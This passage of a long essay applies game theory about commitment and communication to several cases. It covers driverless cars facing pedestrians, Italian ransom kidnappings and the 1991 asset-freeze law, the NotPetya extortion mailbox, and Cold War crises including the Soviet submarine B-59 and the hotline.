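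This chance of a collision makes the car's threat believable, and it is also the safety problem. If a collision counts as a loss of *C* seconds and the approach is long enough, the chance of one in the simplified game is 1/(2*C* − 1). If *C* is a million, that is about one in two million. But a fleet of cars that met a million such pedestrians every day would still hit about one every two days, because of its programming rather than any fault. Human drivers pose a similar threat through carelessness, but a manufacturer would have to plan it, and a court would probably regard the result as wilful.

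The car may not gain by playing Chicken. A car that always yielded at once would lose one second per meeting. In the table, a car that plays Chicken from ten turns away loses the same on average, because collisions cancel out the roughly half a second it saves in delay. The pedestrian, who would lose nothing against a car that always yielded, also loses a second. The argument for the threat is stronger on a crowded street, where a car that yields to everyone might never get through.

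A manufacturer could try to bluff by letting people think its cars sometimes don't stop, but the bluff would be hard to keep up. Pedestrians can't learn much about the next human driver from the last one, but cars running the same software will all behave alike, so anyone who discovers that one of them always stops knows that the rest do too.

### A slow car in a laboratory

In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) tested the model for the first time with a real driverless vehicle and real people. For safety, the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres a second, and a passenger on board could stop it by releasing a handle. To slow the 27 pedestrians in proportion, the experimenters made them place one foot on each floor tile. Each pedestrian crossed the vehicle's path 20 times. The vehicle set its speed at random, using the probabilities the model gave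 when a collision was treated as equivalent to losing 100 seconds.

The pedestrians' chance of having yielded rose from almost zero at four metres to near certainty close to the collision point, as the model predicts. They won 57 percent of the contested moments. That figure is weak evidence of who would win on a street, because the experimenters gave the vehicle a better starting position after each pedestrian win and a worse one after each loss.

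The passenger had to make three emergency stops. All three pedestrians said afterwards that they had been testing him deliberately and wouldn't have been so aggressive without the safety handle. They took advantage of the one party who was certain to give way, as Millard-Ball would have expected.

The model fitted the pedestrians' behaviour best when a collision counted as a loss of only three seconds. In traffic, Soni and Fox would have expected millions of seconds. The participants knew that the vehicle was slow and that somebody would stop it, so they had little to fear. Soni and Fox also suggest that people may have been avoiding the discomfort of having a machine come too close. If so, a car might be able to discourage people through small, frequent intrusions into their personal space, without threatening anybody with injury.

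Schelling described a similar solution for tanks in a footnote to *The Art of Commitment*. Rioters facing a tank doubt that its crew would do anything as extreme as crush or shoot them. He reported that the tanks were protected instead by a mildly electrified bumper, which worked automatically and did so little harm that nobody could doubt it would be used. Engineers working on driverless cars have suggested small water pistols for the same purpose. A car that edges towards people to make them uncomfortable, however, has less room to stop if one of them stumbles, so this smaller threat still carries a risk of collision.

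### Punishing a bully

A car can also punish people by delaying them. *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2019) tested this in an online game about a one-lane bridge. A participant and a computer-controlled car arrived from opposite ends, and whoever started closer had the right of way. Each participant played 20 rounds and earned 13 cents a round, minus a cent for every two seconds they took. For 18 participants, the car always backed off the bridge if they drove onto it out of turn. For another 37, it also backed off, but punished them in the next round by driving onto the bridge first and blocking it for 18 seconds.

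To calculate this punishment, the researchers found the policy that earned the car the most while limiting the participant to two cents, assuming he would respond as well as he could. Without that limit, the car's most profitable policy was always to take the bridge first, whoever had the right of way. A policy meant only to hurt the participant would have blocked the bridge forever.

About 15 percent of participants never bullied the car. All 16 who bullied the car that always backed off did it again, but only 17 of the 31 who were punished did. One participant said he had pursued his own interests because the other car was "completely submissive". Of those facing the submissive car, 32 percent called their own driving fair, compared with 73 percent of those facing the car that retaliated.

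So people exploit a car that always gives way, at least for a few cents in a game where nobody can get hurt, and a car can discourage them without risking a crash. But the punishment worked because the same participant met the same car in the next round. A pedestrian who steps in front of a driverless taxi may never see it again. To punish him later, the cars would have to identify him and share data about him, which many people would find more troubling than slow taxis. A car that blocked a real bridge would also delay everyone waiting behind the person being punished.

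### No driver to stare at

If Guéguen's drivers stopped because a stare felt like an order or a friendly approach, the same stare will have no such effect on a car without a driver. It is also less necessary, since the pedestrian doesn't have to check whether a driver is paying attention. A wave is harder to replace. If the car's software can't interpret hand signals, a pedestrian who wants to let the car go first may have to step back from the kerb, and until he does, both may wait. Murakami's later experiment suggests that the lack of eye contact may matter less than people suppose. If walkers coordinate by watching each other's bodies, a pedestrian might learn most of what he needs to know from a car that slows early and steadily.

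A self-driving car has to judge whether other road users will stop. *Self-Driving Negotiator* (2026), a test for AI systems that drive in simulation, includes a standoff in which the other car either is committed to driving through or will brake. In another scenario, a pedestrian either crosses or lurches towards the road and stops short. A car that can recognise a feint will waste less time waiting for people who are bluffing, but it still has to stop for a person who actually walks out, however well it can read his intentions.

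Designers have tried to make up for the missing driver by putting lights and displays on the outside of the car. A display that invites a pedestrian to cross is easy to believe, because there would be no advantage in showing it if the car were going to keep moving. A display saying that the car won't stop could be a bluff, like a driver's last message in Chicken, so people have reason to ignore it until they have seen such cars keep going.

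In the bridge experiment, the car gave a signal of this sort by honking while a participant bullied it and throughout the round in which it punished him. Cooper and colleagues noticed that without the horn, people didn't understand why the car behaved as it did. They couldn't separate the effect of the horn from that of the punishment, although participants' comments suggested that the lost money mattered more. Participants didn't have to take the signal on trust, because the car was already doing what the horn indicated.

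A light showing only that the car has detected a pedestrian would do the most for his safety, because he would know to stay on the kerb when the light was off. It would also show him what Norman's drivers in Mexico City tried to hide. Once he knows that the car has detected him and can still stop, he can walk out in front of it.

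## Kidnapping and extortion: when either side cannot be contacted

A pedestrian who steps in front of a car only needs the driver to stop, but a kidnapper needs the hostage's family to learn what he wants, find the money, deliver it and believe that paying will bring the hostage home. The equivalent of a collision is the hostage's death, in which the family loses a relative and the kidnapper loses his ransom.

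Either side may hope to gain from being impossible to contact. A kidnapper can demand a ransom by a deadline and then disappear, so the family seems to be the only one who can prevent the hostage's death. If nobody can contact the family, it never receives the demand, and a kidnapper who knows this in advance has no reason to seize the hostage.

### What a kidnapper has to hear

Suppose a kidnapper tells a family that he will kill the hostage unless they pay by Friday, and then cuts off all contact. He no longer has to listen to pleas or offers of half the money. But like the driver who can't see, he isn't committed, because he can still change his mind on Friday, when killing the hostage would gain him nothing.

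A kidnapper could commit himself by leaving the hostage with a guard who has orders to kill on Friday and whom nobody can contact. Schelling noted that criminals employ thugs and sadists as guards because such people will plausibly carry out a threat even when their employer would see no profit in doing so. But the family has the last clear chance only if paying can still stop the killing. If nobody can contact the guard, nobody can tell him that the family has paid. The hostage will die either way, and a family that understands this will not pay.

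A kidnapper therefore wants to be unreachable except to receive payment. Ordinary businesses manage this by handing unpaid bills to a collection agency, which Schelling described as a way of being unavailable to hear debtors' pleas or threats. This is harder for a kidnapper, who has to deliver his demand, prove that the hostage is alive, collect the money and convince the family that he will keep his promise to release the hostage. Each of these steps can lead the police to him.

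The amount a family will pay depends on how much they think paying raises the chance of the hostage's return. Suppose they would give 5 billion lire to be certain of getting him back. If they think paying will raise the chance from 50 to 70 percent, it is worth 1 billion to them. If they think paying will not change the chance, it is worth nothing to them, however terrible the threat.

### Letters with no return address

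Three armed men kidnapped Giuseppe Soffiantini, an Italian textile manufacturer, from his house near Brescia in June 1997. A 1998 parliamentary report, excerpted by Mazzenzana (2017) in *Relazione sui sequestri di persona a scopo di estorsione*, describes the kidnappers' first contacts as one-way. The first was a letter demanding 20 billion lire, addressed to a priest who had once served in Soffiantini's parish. The police intercepted it, and the kidnappers kept using letters.

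The kidnappers held Soffiantini for 237 days and cut off part of both his ears. The Independent's *Hostage freed* reports that they demanded 10 billion lire, about £3.4 million, and received 5 billion. So their letters had left them free to accept less, unlike the travelling buyer's oath, which fixed the price of the house.

The kidnappers also tried to shift the blame to Soffiantini's family. One of them told him that his sons would rather have him home in pieces than part with the money. The parliamentary report interprets such remarks as an attempt to convince hostages that their relatives are responsible for their captivity. The kidnappers could have released him at any time, so his family were never the only people who could save him.

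Kidnappers who are difficult to trace can still hear public appeals, and hostages' families know this. *Kidnappings by the ’Ndrangheta* (Barbieri and Mete, 2021), a study of the Calabrian mafia, describes how the entertainer Adriano Celentano appealed directly to a young boy's kidnappers during a popular television programme. In 1989 Angela Montagna, whose son Cesare Casella was a hostage, appeared in chains in the main square of Locri, near where she believed the kidnappers were holding him.

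Casella's case also shows that kidnappers may not keep their promises. A gang seized him in Pavia in January 1988 and demanded 8 billion lire, then lowered the demand to 1 billion, roughly a million euros in today's money. After the family paid in August, the gang called the payment a first instalment and asked for 2 billion more.

Manganelli, an official who gave evidence to the parliamentary inquiry, said that this had happened repeatedly in Calabrian kidnappings. The gangs often divided the work, so the men who seized a hostage knew nothing about what happened to him afterwards. This protected them from one another, but must also have made it hard for a family to know whether the person they were bargaining with could deliver the hostage. Families often looked for an influential local figure who could contact the gang and help hold it to the agreement.

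The hostage's promise must be believable as well as the kidnapper's, since a kidnapper may keep or kill a hostage for fear that he will talk. Schelling pointed out that both might want the hostage to be able to bind himself to silence. A desperate hostage could confess to something shameful, or do it in front of his captor, so that the captor could later blackmail him into silence.

After Casella's family had paid, the kidnappers went from frequent contact to a long silence, and attempts to make a second payment failed. The gang got no money while they were silent. When they got in touch again in December 1989, they had to specify a vehicle and a go-between, and on Christmas Eve they named the place. The Carabinieri, Italy's military police, sent an identical but armoured car with one officer driving and another in the boot. They wounded and captured one of the three kidnappers who came to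 collect.

A special police unit had advised paying the second instalment because the kidnappers controlled the mountains, while its counterpart in the Carabinieri thought an ambush was possible. The ambush didn't free Casella, but the captured man sent messages from prison to keep him alive. Casella escaped at the end of January 1990, after 743 days in captivity.

In *Nuove norme in tema di sequestro di persona con estorsione*, a bill she put before the Italian Senate, Fumagalli Carulli (1996) argued for keeping such contacts open. She wrote that negotiating the ransom had often led kidnappers into serious mistakes, which allowed the police to catch them quickly. In her view, silence helps the kidnapper, which is true of silence towards the police, but a kidnapper who never contacts anyone can't collect a ransom.

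### The closed mailbox

In June 2017 the German email provider Posteo cut off a group of extortionists in the middle of an attack. Malicious software called NotPetya had locked files on computers and displayed a demand for payment in Bitcoin. Fortune (2017) reported that victims who paid were to email details of their payment, and a code identifying their installation, to a Posteo address. Without that message, the attackers couldn't match a payment to a computer.

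Posteo blocked the attackers' email account on 27 June. According to Neowin (2017), from midday the attackers could not open the mailbox or send messages from it, and nobody could write to it. The ransom note gave no other way to contact them. TechSpot (2017) counted 29 payments at the time, totalling $7,497.

The attackers had already locked the files, so closing the mailbox couldn't prevent that damage. People who heard about the closure in time had a reason not to pay, but anyone who paid without knowing about it lost their money as well as their files.

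Jason Truppi of the security firm Tanium described the dilemma to Gizmodo (2017). A provider could leave the account open so that people could recover their files, or close it so that future attackers would expect to earn nothing. He thought it was probably better to leave it open. His argument holds only if the attackers would have kept their promise to restore the files.

The victims probably couldn't have recovered their files anyway. Sailer (2017), writing for Deutsche Telekom, explained that NotPetya was only made to look like an older extortion program called Petya. Security researchers soon found that the code it showed victims was random and could not unlock anything. Posteo therefore did the victims little harm by closing the mailbox, although it could hardly have known this at midday on the first day. With a genuine extortionist, closing the mailbox would have destroyed their best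 chance of recovery.

### Nobody at home

A threat can't influence someone who never receives it. Schelling observed that a racketeer can't sell protection if he never finds his customer at home. A witness in custody can't be intimidated into giving false testimony if nobody can tell him what to say. A parent's threat to punish a crying child fails if the child is crying too loudly to hear it, and Schelling suspected that children sometimes know this.

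Employers can protect their staff in the same way. Rotating watchmen and policemen, or assigning them in random pairs, makes them harder to threaten or bribe. Schelling's soldiers facing a riot have a similar defence, and he suggested that troops who speak a different language from the crowd may have it automatically.

Shakespeare's *Measure for Measure* gave him an example of someone who would have done better to stay away. Angelo, governing Vienna in the Duke's absence, has condemned Claudio to death, and Claudio's sister Isabella comes to plead for his life. Angelo demands that she sleep with him, and when she refuses, he threatens to have her brother tortured to death. Angelo gains nothing from the torture itself, so the threat is useful to him only when someone who cares about Claudio is there to hear it.

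Someone who expects a threat can cut off communication openly, because the other party may see no point in making a threat even if he knows the reason. But the target has to cut off communication before the other party commits himself. Once a messenger is on his way with a committed threat, Schelling wrote, "it does no good to be incredulous, or out of town", because the target's absence only prevents him from giving way in time.

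Schelling proposed a "perhaps impractical" law under which the authorities would immediately confine all of a kidnapping victim's friends and relatives, leaving the kidnapper with nobody to ask for a ransom. The law could protect only people who hadn't yet been seized, and only if kidnappers knew about it and expected the authorities to enforce it. It would come too late for someone already seized, because the kidnapper would have taken the risk and would now have to decide what to do with a hostage for whom he couldn't collect a ransom.

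Threats can also fail when the target hears them clearly. A bank clerk can't hand a robber the contents of a vault with a time lock. A voter could obey an order to support a particular candidate, but a compulsory secret ballot prevents him from proving that he did, so an extortionist can't make punishment depend on his compliance.

### Italy freezes the money

In 1991 Italy passed a law that worked something like a time lock on the property of kidnap victims' families. Some magistrates had already been freezing families' assets on their own initiative, including in the Casella case. The law made freezing compulsory for the assets of the victim's spouse and of relatives living in the same household, and optional for those of other relatives. According to Fumagalli Carulli, it also invalidated transactions meant to turn property into ransom money.

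The law also restricted negotiation. Another Senate bill, *Modifica alle misure in materia di sequestri di persona* (Campus, Caruso and colleagues, 1996), explained that relatives could still negotiate lawfully, but other people acting for them could not. A kidnapper could therefore still communicate his demand to the family, but the law aimed to leave them unable to meet it. It also deprived them of go-betweens who might have helped secure the hostage's release. The Irish Times' *The ransom option* described the ban too broadly, as making attempts to negotiate with kidnappers a crime.

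Kidnapping became much rarer, but most of the decline came before the law. These averages come from the yearly victim counts in the parliamentary report.

| Period | Average number of victims a year |
|---|---|
| 1975–1984 | 48.9 |
| 1985–1990 | 12.0 |
| 1992–1997 | 4.7 |

The average fell by about three quarters between the first two periods and by another three fifths after the law. The later fall is large enough that the law may have had a real effect, but the existing decline might have produced a similar fall without it.

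Roberto Pennisi, an anti-mafia prosecutor, gave the parliamentary inquiry another explanation. He said the Calabrian mafia gave up kidnapping in 1991 because it had come to dominate the cocaine trade, which earned far more and attracted less attention. The clans of Reggio Calabria also ended a long war that year, and their new joint leadership wanted quiet. Barbieri and Mete give more weight to politics and policing. By 1990 voters were angry about kidnapping, the state was removing prison privileges from convicted kidnappers, and the Carabinieri had shot dead four men during an attempted abduction.

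The drugs trade may have made the law more effective, in which case the two explanations don't compete. Suppose a kidnapping costs a gang the equivalent of 500 million lire in expenses and risk, and a ransom would bring in 5 billion. The gang will gain on average if the chance of payment is above one in ten, so a law that blocks seven ransoms in ten won't deter it. If the same men could make 2 billion from cocaine instead, they would need a chance above one in two for kidnapping to be the better choice, so the same law would deter them.

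### Who was still paying

The law froze the family's money, which could deter kidnappers only if they didn't expect anyone else, such as the government, to pay. The parliamentary report counted six more kidnappings in Calabria in 1992 and 1993. The victims weren't rich, and the kidnappers didn't belong to the mafia. Pennisi thought the kidnappers expected someone else to pay if the family couldn't, and many people at the time believed parts of the state had secretly paid ransoms.

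The report concluded that these kidnappings stopped when that expectation proved wrong, because only relatives had paid in those years. Barbieri and Mete doubt that the state changed its habits so quickly. They think ransoms very likely continued after 1991, and suspect that the Interior Ministry kept up its secret contacts until the mafia was already abandoning kidnapping. They acknowledge that no one can expect to see documents on such payments, so the evidence can't settle the question.

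In the Soffiantini case, a large ransom still got through. The prosecutor in Brescia applied for permission to make controlled payments, which the authorities could supervise. Soffiantini recalled that his captors became vicious when they expected money and the police arrived instead. Each successful payment also gave the next gang a reason to doubt that a family could not pay.

In Sardinia, where kidnapping had a much longer history, the law seems to have changed how long hostages were held. Detotto, McCannon and Vannini (2012), in *Understanding Ransom Kidnapping and Its Duration*, studied 134 hostages who survived kidnappings there between 1960 and 2010. In their model, the family's offer rises over time, and the kidnapper waits as long as the expected increase outweighs the cost and danger of another day. Freezing the family's assets can encourage him to settle at once, before the authorities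 act. If he doesn't, the family may need months to borrow secretly from friends.

The cases after 1991 fit this account. Some lasted only a few days, while the long ones averaged about 200 days. Across all these cases, Detotto and his co-authors found that the law had no clear effect on duration until they accounted for kidnappings having grown longer for decades. Relative to that trend, captivity was shorter after the law. But only about 17 of their cases came after it, and families may never have reported some of the shortest kidnappings.

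### The hostage already taken

Campus and colleagues thought the law had only made matters worse in Sardinia, by lengthening captivity and driving families away from the police and towards criminals or moneylenders. They cited a former chief anti-mafia prosecutor of Sardinia, who had blamed the freeze for the death of a hostage after a long imprisonment. One prosecutor's judgement can't establish how often this happened, and neither can the Sardinian study, which excluded hostages who died. Barbieri and Mete found no marked change over time in the share of Italian hostages who died, apart from a brief rise in 1989, before the law.

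The moral objection to a ban on ransom payments, which doesn't depend on these figures, is that a family that could save a hostage by paying has to risk his life to protect strangers whom nobody has kidnapped yet. Most families would pay if they were allowed to, even if they would all have been safer in a country where nobody could. This is the best argument for a ban, which takes the choice away from everyone in advance, and it is also why the ban seems so cruel to a family whose relative is already a hostage.

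A rough calculation shows when refusing to pay a ransom would save lives overall. Detotto and colleagues cite Brandt and Sandler's estimate that each concession to hostage takers leads to two or three more abductions. Of the 654 Italian kidnappings that Barbieri and Mete examined, 79, or about 12 percent, ended in the hostage's death. If paying one ransom led to two more kidnappings with the same death rate, it would cause about 0.24 later deaths on average. Refusing would then save lives if it raised the current hostage's risk of death by less than 24 percentage points. But Brandt and Sandler's estimate comes from research on terrorism, and refusing can't deter kidnappers who don't hear about the refusal or don't believe it.

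Fumagalli Carulli wanted to avoid this choice by letting families negotiate as long as they kept the police informed. Judges would freeze only the assets of the victim and of people who withheld information. She hoped that kidnappers who knew the police were following the negotiations would be more likely to give up. Her proposal would have made better use of contact with the kidnappers, but it would also have made ransoms easier to pay, which would have weakened the freeze as a deterrent.

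The criminal law also affects whether a kidnapper who can't collect a ransom releases the hostage or kills him. Detotto, McCannon and Vannini (2015), in *Evidence of marginal deterrence*, found that deaths in Italian kidnappings became more common after the state raised the penalty for kidnapping, which reduced the extra punishment for murder. The death rate fell after the state then raised the penalty for murder. Fumagalli Carulli's bill did not change the prison terms for kidnapping, partly because she feared that bringing them any closer to those for murder would encourage kidnappers to kill.

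## Crises between states: leaders who go silent

A government that only wants its enemy to stay where he is can leave the next decision to him and wait. Unlike a kidnapper, who has to stay in touch with the family to collect his ransom, it has nothing to collect. Schelling gave several examples in *The Art of Commitment*, including Xenophon's soldiers, who had a ravine at their backs and left their enemy to choose between attacking them and going away.

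In the Cold War, geography did the same for the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev. American, British and French troops occupied West Berlin, which lay deep inside communist East Germany. According to a story Schelling repeats, Khrushchev remarked that Berlin wasn't worth a war. When someone reminded him that it wasn't worth one to him either, he answered that "you are the ones that have to cross a frontier". If the Soviet Union closed the roads to the city, Western troops would have to fight their way in, so the West would have the last clear chance to avoid a war that both sides feared.

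The West also gave the Soviets a frontier to cross. Seven thousand American soldiers, or 12,000 counting their allies, could not have held West Berlin against the Soviet army. "Bluntly, they can die," Schelling wrote, and the United States could hardly have lost them without responding. The garrison made retreat humiliating rather than physically impossible, so it worked like a driver bringing friends along to watch him, not like a driver throwing out his steering wheel.

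When East Germany built a wall through Berlin in 1961, the same reasoning worked in the Soviets' favour, because Western soldiers would have had to use force to remove it. The garrison had committed the West to defending its own sectors, but the West's commitment to Berlin as a whole was vague. Western governments decided they were not obliged to tear down the Wall, as Schelling thought the Soviets had probably expected.

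A government can also do this to an ally. Chiang Kai-shek, the leader of the Chinese Nationalists on Taiwan, moved many of his best troops to Quemoy, a small island near the mainland. He could hardly have evacuated them under attack, so if the communists invaded, the troops would have to fight and the United States would probably have to rescue them. American officials had little desire to take risks for Quemoy and might have preferred that the communists had captured it in 1949.

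### Soldiers who must not believe their own government

Nobody in Berlin or on Quemoy had to stop listening, but two European countries told their soldiers to ignore certain orders if they were invaded. They were preparing for an invader who might not need to defeat the army because he could frighten or capture the government that commanded it.

On the day Germany invaded Norway in April 1940, the Norwegian fascist Vidkun Quisling went on the radio, proclaimed himself head of the government and called off the mobilisation. In 1949 Norway directed its officers to mobilise after an armed attack whether or not the government told them to. They were to assume that any order to stop was false, and to keep resisting even if the enemy threatened to bomb Norwegian cities. Switzerland had put a similar order in every soldier's service book in April 1940. It declared that the Swiss would fight, and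 that anything suggesting otherwise, whatever its source, was enemy propaganda.

These orders make an army unreachable to its own government. An invader who puts a gun to the prime minister's head gains nothing, because the army won't believe the surrender he dictates. But he can still end the fighting by going home, since the soldiers can see whether he has left. The kidnapper's guard with orders to kill on Friday had no way to see that the family had paid.

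Schelling thought that both governments had mainly wanted to keep up discipline and morale. He offered no evidence that a potential invader knew of the orders or changed his plans because of them. Germany never invaded Switzerland, but there are many other possible reasons. The orders also carry a risk, because soldiers might not believe their own government if it told them that a border clash had been a mistake or that it had made peace.

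Mossadegh, the Iranian leader whom British and American diplomats struggled to warn, seemed to have a similar defence without planning it. Reports described him wearing pyjamas and weeping, and Schelling compared threatening him to threatening a new puppy. But Mossadegh had a Swiss doctorate in law and may have fully understood the diplomats. If he was only pretending not to understand, the pretence would have protected him just as well for as long as the diplomats believed it.

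In either case it protected him only against threats. In August 1953 the American and British intelligence services helped overthrow him. A government that can't get through to a weaker opponent may give up on persuasion and use force. The opponent then loses the chance to back down that a threat would have given him.

### The warnings of 1950

In the autumn of 1950, American and other United Nations forces pursued the defeated North Korean army towards the Yalu River, the border with China. China tried to warn the Americans that it would fight rather than let them occupy all of North Korea. The two governments had no diplomatic relations, so the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, gave the warning to the Indian ambassador in Beijing. Officials in Washington distrusted the ambassador and suspected a bluff.

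Schelling knew of these warnings from the political scientist Allen Whiting's book *China Crosses the Yalu* (1960). He couldn't tell whether the Americans had failed to receive, understand or believe the message, or whether the sender or the receiver was at fault. But he was sure that if the Americans had received it correctly, they wouldn't have spread out their forces so vulnerably. China attacked, and the war lasted until July 1953.

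China's army had entered North Korea secretly, which Schelling found hard to explain. If the army had been visible near Pyongyang, it might have stopped the advance by leaving the Americans to decide whether to start a second war. Because it was hidden, it could win a battle by surprise but couldn't deter anybody. China may have decided that it could no longer have both surprise and deterrence, or that a warning the Americans had already ignored wasn't worth repeating.

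The communist side had also misjudged the Americans earlier that year, when North Korea invaded the South. Secretary of State Dean Acheson had given a speech describing an American defence perimeter that excluded South Korea, and historians have argued about whether it encouraged the invasion. Schelling knew of no decisive evidence that it did. He also doubted that anyone in May 1950 could have confidently predicted the American response, because it depended on what President Truman would decide when the time came. The Americans didn't yet know what they would do, so even perfect communication couldn't have told the communist side.

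### A submarine out of contact

On 1 October 1962 four Soviet diesel submarines left the Kola Peninsula for Cuba. The American navy did not know that each carried a nuclear torpedo about as powerful as the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima.

Later that month President Kennedy announced a blockade of Cuba. Burr and Blanton (2002), in *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis*, describe how the Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, told the navy to signal any submarines it found to surface and identify themselves. The signal was four or five small explosions, after which a submarine should come up heading east. The National Security Archive (2012), a research institute in Washington, published the navy's message setting out this procedure. The State Department passed the procedure on to other governments, including the Soviet Foreign Ministry. The submarine commanders said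 many years later that it never reached them, and to anyone who didn't know the procedure, the explosions sounded like an attack.

Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, was aboard B-59, one of its submarines. In a 1997 talk, *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, he described days of explosions, temperatures of 50°C and above, and sailors fainting. The submarines had unreliable contact with headquarters, and their crews followed events around Cuba through snatches of American public radio. They realised the situation was tense, but learned only after returning home that it had been on the verge of war.

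The captains' instructions made a misunderstanding more dangerous. They could use conventional weapons if the head of the navy ordered it or if someone attacked them. According to the National Security Archive, they also had oral instructions to use the nuclear torpedo if the Americans attacked and holed the hull. A captain who couldn't reach Moscow therefore had to judge for himself whether the explosions were an attack. Some American sailors made this harder. In an account on the National Security Archive's website, John Peterson, a lieutenant on the destroyer nearest to B-59, recalled that he and his crew resented having to use only practice charges and stuffed hand grenades into toilet-roll tubes.

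On 27 October B-59 ran out of battery power and had to surface. Accounts differ on what its captain, Valentin Savitsky, did that day. Vadim Orlov, who led radio interception on board, said that Savitsky, worn out and unable to contact Moscow, ordered the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo while they were still underwater, but that Arkhipov calmed him down and they decided to surface. Burr and Blanton reported in 2002 that the other captains did not believe Savitsky would have given such an order.

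One of those captains, Ryurik Ketov, nevertheless told a similar story in 2012 (National Security Archive, 2022). In his version, B-59 had already surfaced in the dark, and American aircraft and ships were harassing it. Savitsky thought war had started. He called for an urgent dive and the nuclear torpedo, but the signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the conning tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and called Savitsky back. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

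Arkhipov was more guarded in his own talk. He said an aircraft's searchlights had blinded the captain so badly that he couldn't give orders, and that by the time he could see again, the aircraft was clearly firing past them. But he added that a captain might instinctively have dived at the first shots, and that under water nobody would have asked whether the aircraft had been aiming at them. The National Security Archive takes this as implicit confirmation of the other accounts. None of the men who described Savitsky's order had witnessed the exchange on the tower, so it is still uncertain how close he came to firing. A launch would also have required two other officers to confirm his order. The misunderstanding about the signals is much better documented.

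B-59 was unreachable and carried a nuclear torpedo that should have made any destroyer captain cautious, but the Americans knew neither fact and so took no extra care. They behaved like driver A when he wrongly assumes that B can see him. The danger passed once B-59 surfaced, where Arkhipov could recognise a signal and the crew could reply. After recharging its batteries, the submarine dived and escaped.

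### Leaving something to chance

Governments seldom want to be permanently in the position of Kahn's driver, because they worry about what their subordinates might do and expect to know more later. The Soviet Union kept some control even over its submarines when war was close. Burr and Blanton recount that another captain, Nikolai Shumkov, ordered his torpedoes prepared because he wanted to impress the Communist Party's officer on board. The officer responsible for the nuclear torpedo's security warned him that they couldn't arm it without permission from headquarters.

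Leaders sometimes claim to have given up control. In 1959 Khrushchev told the American politician Averell Harriman that if the West sent tanks to defend Berlin, "our rockets will fly automatically", and his colleagues around the table repeated "automatically" in chorus. Schelling thought the United States should have something better to rely on than such a ritual. A government would have to go much further to make its threat automatic. French commentators proposed legally removing their country's nuclear force from civilian control, and others suggested giving nuclear weapons to German troops, who might be less reluctant to use them.

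Schelling's answer to this difficulty was a "threat that leaves something to chance". A government can threaten an opponent by taking a step that makes war somewhat more likely, without knowing whether war will follow, even if it would never start that war deliberately. He understood the commitment to Berlin this way. Nobody had specified what the West would do after an attack on the city, and its real threat was to "initiate a process that may quickly get out of hand".

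Suppose Berlin is worth 10 to each side and a nuclear war would mean a loss of 1,000 for each. Neither would start a nuclear war over Berlin, so neither can credibly threaten to. But if their troops confront each other on the road to the city, there may be a 0.2 percent chance each day of a war that neither government wants. Each side's expected loss is then 2 per day. A government that expects the other to back down within four days will do better by staying, and the other government knows this. If both stay for a month, the chance of war reaches about 6 percent.

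Either side can stop this confrontation on any day, so neither has left the other with the only chance to prevent a war. The government that can bear the risk of war longer wins. If war comes, both sides lose their chance to prevent it at the same moment, and neither knows in advance when that will be.

A speech can also change the risk. In October 1962 Kennedy declared that if any nuclear missile from Cuba struck a country in the Western hemisphere, the United States would make "a full retaliatory response upon the Soviet Union". This contradicted his administration's policy of responding in proportion to an attack. But Schelling pointed out that even if the sentence was only rhetoric, officials would probably have treated it as policy in the atmosphere of that day. The speech made it somewhat more likely that a single explosion would lead to all-out war.

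The historian Francis Gavin thinks that this approach was dangerous and relied on bad history. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* (Gavin, 2026) examines a memo on Berlin that Schelling wrote for the American government and that Kennedy read in July 1961. Schelling advised that if the United States used nuclear weapons, it should choose targets to convey the risk of going on to Soviet leaders, not for their military value. Gavin asks how those leaders could have distinguished such a message from the start of an all-out attack. B-59's crew had the same trouble interpreting far smaller explosions that came with written instructions.

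Paul Nitze, a senior defence official in the 1960s, later called the idea "a mug's game". He reasoned that if the United States used three weapons, the Soviets might use six and the Americans twelve, until somebody decided to stop sending messages and strike first. Gavin also holds Schelling's ideas partly responsible for the gradual bombing of North Vietnam, which a friend and protégé of Schelling's helped to plan. The Johnson administration hoped that measured attacks would persuade North Vietnam to stop supporting the insurgency in the South. North Vietnam went on fighting, as Zagare and Kilgour would expect of an opponent who thinks yielding is worse than a collision.

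Gavin also finds little evidence that accidents or runaway military plans have been a main cause of modern wars. Most historians now think that governments chose war in July 1914 for political reasons. Schelling and his colleagues believed that each country's mobilisation had forced the next, and they feared that military machinery could again drag governments into a war nobody wanted. They also treated Pearl Harbor as an attack out of nowhere. The place was a surprise, but both governments had understood that American demands would probably lead to war with Japan.

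If he is right, the threat that leaves something to chance is both safer and weaker than Schelling supposed. Suppose the daily risk in the Berlin example is 0.01 percent instead of 0.2 percent. Each side's expected loss is then only 0.1 per day. A government could hold out for more than three months before the risk outweighed the prize, so it would have little reason to leave out of fear. Gavin also points out that Schelling looked for ways to reduce the danger of an unwanted war in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), written with Morton Halperin, but advised governments to exploit that danger in his other books.

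However, the wars before 1945 may not be a good guide to this risk, because a captain in 1914 couldn't destroy a fleet with one weapon before his government heard about it. If Savitsky had fired, he would have done so deliberately, but Khrushchev would have seen it as an accident. Burr and Blanton write that the United States would have responded with nuclear weapons. But we can't tell from a near miss how often such incidents would end in war, and B-59 was off Cuba because of choices that political leaders had made.

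### Why governments want a telephone

American and Soviet leaders had no hotline during the Cuban crisis, although a military observer told the South China Morning Post that they had resolved it by talking over one (*China watches for changes to US’ Taiwan policy after Kurt Campbell’s comments*). Their letters went through embassies and took hours to arrive, so Khrushchev had Moscow radio broadcast his acceptance of a settlement to save time. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link.

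A government can use a hotline to explain that an explosion was an accident or that an aircraft had strayed off course before the other side acts on a worse explanation. A hotline also shortens the time in which both sides can commit themselves before either learns of the other's commitment. A leader who answers will hear threats and pleas as well, but answering doesn't oblige him to give way.

Washington and Moscow came to value their communication lines. The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum* reports that diplomats partly credit these lines for the absence of a nuclear confrontation. In 2023, the United States used such a line to tell the Kremlin about President Biden's secret trip to Kyiv a few hours before he left Washington.

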